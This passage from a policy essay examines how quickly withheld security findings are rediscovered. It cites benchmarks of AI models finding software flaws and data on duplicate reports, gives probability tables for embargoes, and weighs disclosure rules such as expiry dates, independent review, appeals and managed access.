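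Both effects appear in *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at the security company AISLE. They used 95 flaws that the company's AI tools had found in real software, and gave ten inexpensive models the files that contained the flaws without describing what was wrong. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four attempts. When the models also had a short briefing on the software, all ten found the same 21 flaws and all ten missed another 11. If each model had succeeded independently at the average rate of 54%, there would probably have been no flaws in either group.

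A laboratory that knows of an easily found flaw should therefore assume that others have found it or soon will, while a harder one may stay secret much longer. Knowing which file to examine made this test much easier than a real search, but models can miss flaws even with that help. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) also gave models the right file, and the best of three public models found only two of six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. In a more open-ended test, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best model found 116 different flaws in the core of Windows, while three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each, so an attacker limited to open-weight models is still at a real disadvantage.

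Software maintainers already see many duplicate discoveries. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, arrive in more than one report. The Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) described different groups reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to add a fix. Bagnall gave no time span, but if outsiders found a third of all secret flaws every 90 days, only about 19% would still be secret after a year. Attackers who find the same flaws do not report them, so the true rate of duplicate discovery may be higher.

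The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who uses AI to find a security flaw to treat that flaw as public. Tom's Hardware reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called handling such flaws on a private list "a waste of time for everybody involved".

### Whether the delay is long enough

The next table applies the formula to three defences that take very different lengths of time.

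| Time the defence needs | Chance the secret lasts at 5.7% a year | At 20% a year | With five independent laboratories at 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, to patch a serious flaw | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |
| Seven months, for Anthropic and OpenAI to upgrade their encryption | 97% | 88% | 52% |
| Three years, until the first federal deadline for new encryption | 84% | 51% | 3.5% |

A short embargo is likely to work in every column, but keeping a method secret until a whole country has replaced its encryption is likely to fail if several capable laboratories are looking for it. The rates are either for software flaws or invented for illustration, and nobody has measured how often people rediscover weaknesses in the mathematics of ciphers. The last column is probably too pessimistic if the laboratories stop looking, as American companies reportedly have, but foreign laboratories may continue.

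Two weeks also covers only writing the patch. Users then have to install it, and they have less time to do so than they used to. Joos (2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's figures for flaws that attackers were known to have used in the first half of 2026. The first confirmed attack came within 80 days of disclosure for half of those flaws, down from 120 days a year earlier, and on or before the day of disclosure for about 23%.

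### Which conditions go with success

The clearest difference between the good and bad outcomes is whether somebody was working on a fix. The engineers who could fix Spectre, Meltdown and the DNA-screening software had the details while the public didn't. But Microsoft could not fix a Windows flaw it didn't know about, and the government's laboratories could not test the national antitoxin against a strain they didn't have. Differential cryptanalysis was a mixed case, because IBM protected users of its own cipher but not users of other ciphers.

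Secrets last longer when few people could discover them, but lasting longer doesn't necessarily make them more useful. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 from the public for only about six months because many groups could copy it. A general attack on ciphers stayed secret longer because few outsiders in the 1970s were looking for one. Only one team had the unusual botulinum strain, which made the secret easy to keep but also let a mistaken belief about the antitoxin last for years.

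Dangerous knowledge also does less harm when using it requires a scarce material or skill, so secrecy is only part of the reason the harm has been limited. Three young physicists could design a credible atomic bomb from public sources, but they would still have needed plutonium to build it. Keeping a bomb design secret therefore prevents less harm when an attacker has no plutonium.

The effect of a fixed end date is hard to isolate. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws had a planned publication date, but their discoverers had also told the people who could fix them. US official secrets have declassification dates, often 25 years away, and these have not prevented overclassification. A date probably helps only if it is close enough to make somebody hurry.

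Nine cases are too few to show which of these four conditions matters most. The conditions can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and most of those have no example. The cases also overlap, since the NSA helped keep at least three of the nine secrets in the first table and Anthropic helped keep four.

### Secrets that nobody has heard about

Historians can study a secret only after it comes out, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose an agency has 100 secrets, each with a 5% chance of coming out in any year. After 20 years, about 64 will be public. Those 64 will have lasted about eight years on average, but the average for all 100 will eventually be about 20 years. RAND's study largely avoided this problem because its researchers could count flaws that were still secret.

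The harm that secrecy prevents is also hard to see. A terrorist who gives up for lack of a recipe leaves no record, while the WannaCry attack led to thousands of cancelled hospital appointments. This makes secrecy look worse than it is. But some of the harm it causes is hard to see too. Nobody notices the invention that a patent would have inspired if it hadn't been kept secret, or the mistake that a colleague could have corrected. These two biases can't be measured well enough to offset one against the other.

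In the original version of their study, Herr and colleagues combined their rediscovery rate with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA was keeping secret. They concluded that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws detected in use each year. That figure depended heavily on guesswork. Herr and colleagues later lowered their rediscovery rate, and outsiders still don't know how many flaws the NSA keeps.

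### Rules that could limit the cost

Thompson argues that citizens in a democracy can judge the rule for keeping secrets without seeing each secret. This works only if such a rule exists. Governments and researchers have tried several kinds of rule, and AI companies have adopted a few.

Expiry dates have the longest record. US official secrets and most software embargoes have them. The Linux kernel documentation allows a finished fix for a flaw that is still private to be delayed for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Dates work less well when the secret-keeper must also enforce them. In 2026, more than 150 of Anthropic's findings passed the deadline in the company's own disclosure policy without any published update, according to VulnCheck figures reported by The Next Web.

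No AI company appears to have set a date for releasing the safety evidence it withholds from the public. Setting a release date would be riskier for a method of attacking encryption, because the date might arrive before people have upgraded. Whoever withholds the information could ask for more time, but someone else should decide whether to grant it.

Announcing that information has been withheld does little harm when the announcement doesn't identify the target. METR did this when it listed the evidence it could not discuss. Linux developers ask people who report AI-found flaws to mention that they have a working demonstration but not to publish it. The encryption weaknesses had few plausible targets, so people immediately began guessing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings rattled markets for a week before the government and the two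 companies issued statements to calm people.

Review of secrecy decisions is common, but the reviewers are seldom very independent. Only government departments sit on the board that decides whether to disclose software flaws, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. The interagency panel on classification has often overruled agencies, which suggests that even reviewers inside the government catch mistakes. Nobody seems to have tried giving an outside body a legal right to inspect any AI company's withheld findings, one it would keep even after an unwelcome report.

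Such a body would also need a good method. Judge Warren was independent of both sides in the hydrogen bomb case, but he never estimated how much the article raised the chance of nuclear war. The body could require reviewers to write down the chance of rediscovery each year, how long a fix will take, and who is working on it. Once the information became public, others could compare those estimates with what happened, and reviewers would gradually learn whether they were too cautious.

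Appeals against secrecy have a mixed record. Inventors under wartime secrecy orders could not appeal. Authors in the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers could appeal to a five-member committee and were free to ignore its advice. People can appeal against US classification decisions, but the backlog is now so long that many classifications may expire before the appeals are heard. AI companies offer no such appeal, and one would work only if they also had to announce that a withheld finding exists.

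Managed access addresses the most harmful failure in these cases, which was keeping knowledge from people who could have used it for defence. Project Glasswing and the DNA-screening arrangement both provide managed access, but in 2012 no US agency was willing to run such a system for the bird flu papers. Bagnall points out another reason to include many defenders. AI makes it easier to build an attack from a published patch, so it has become more important for everyone to install the patch at the same time.

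But each additional organization makes a leak more likely. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a year, a secret shared with 50 organizations has a 61% chance of surviving the year, and one shared with 200 has a 13% chance. If the 200 organizations only have to keep the secret for a month, the chance rises to 85%, so a company can tell many more defenders for the same risk when the repair will be quick.
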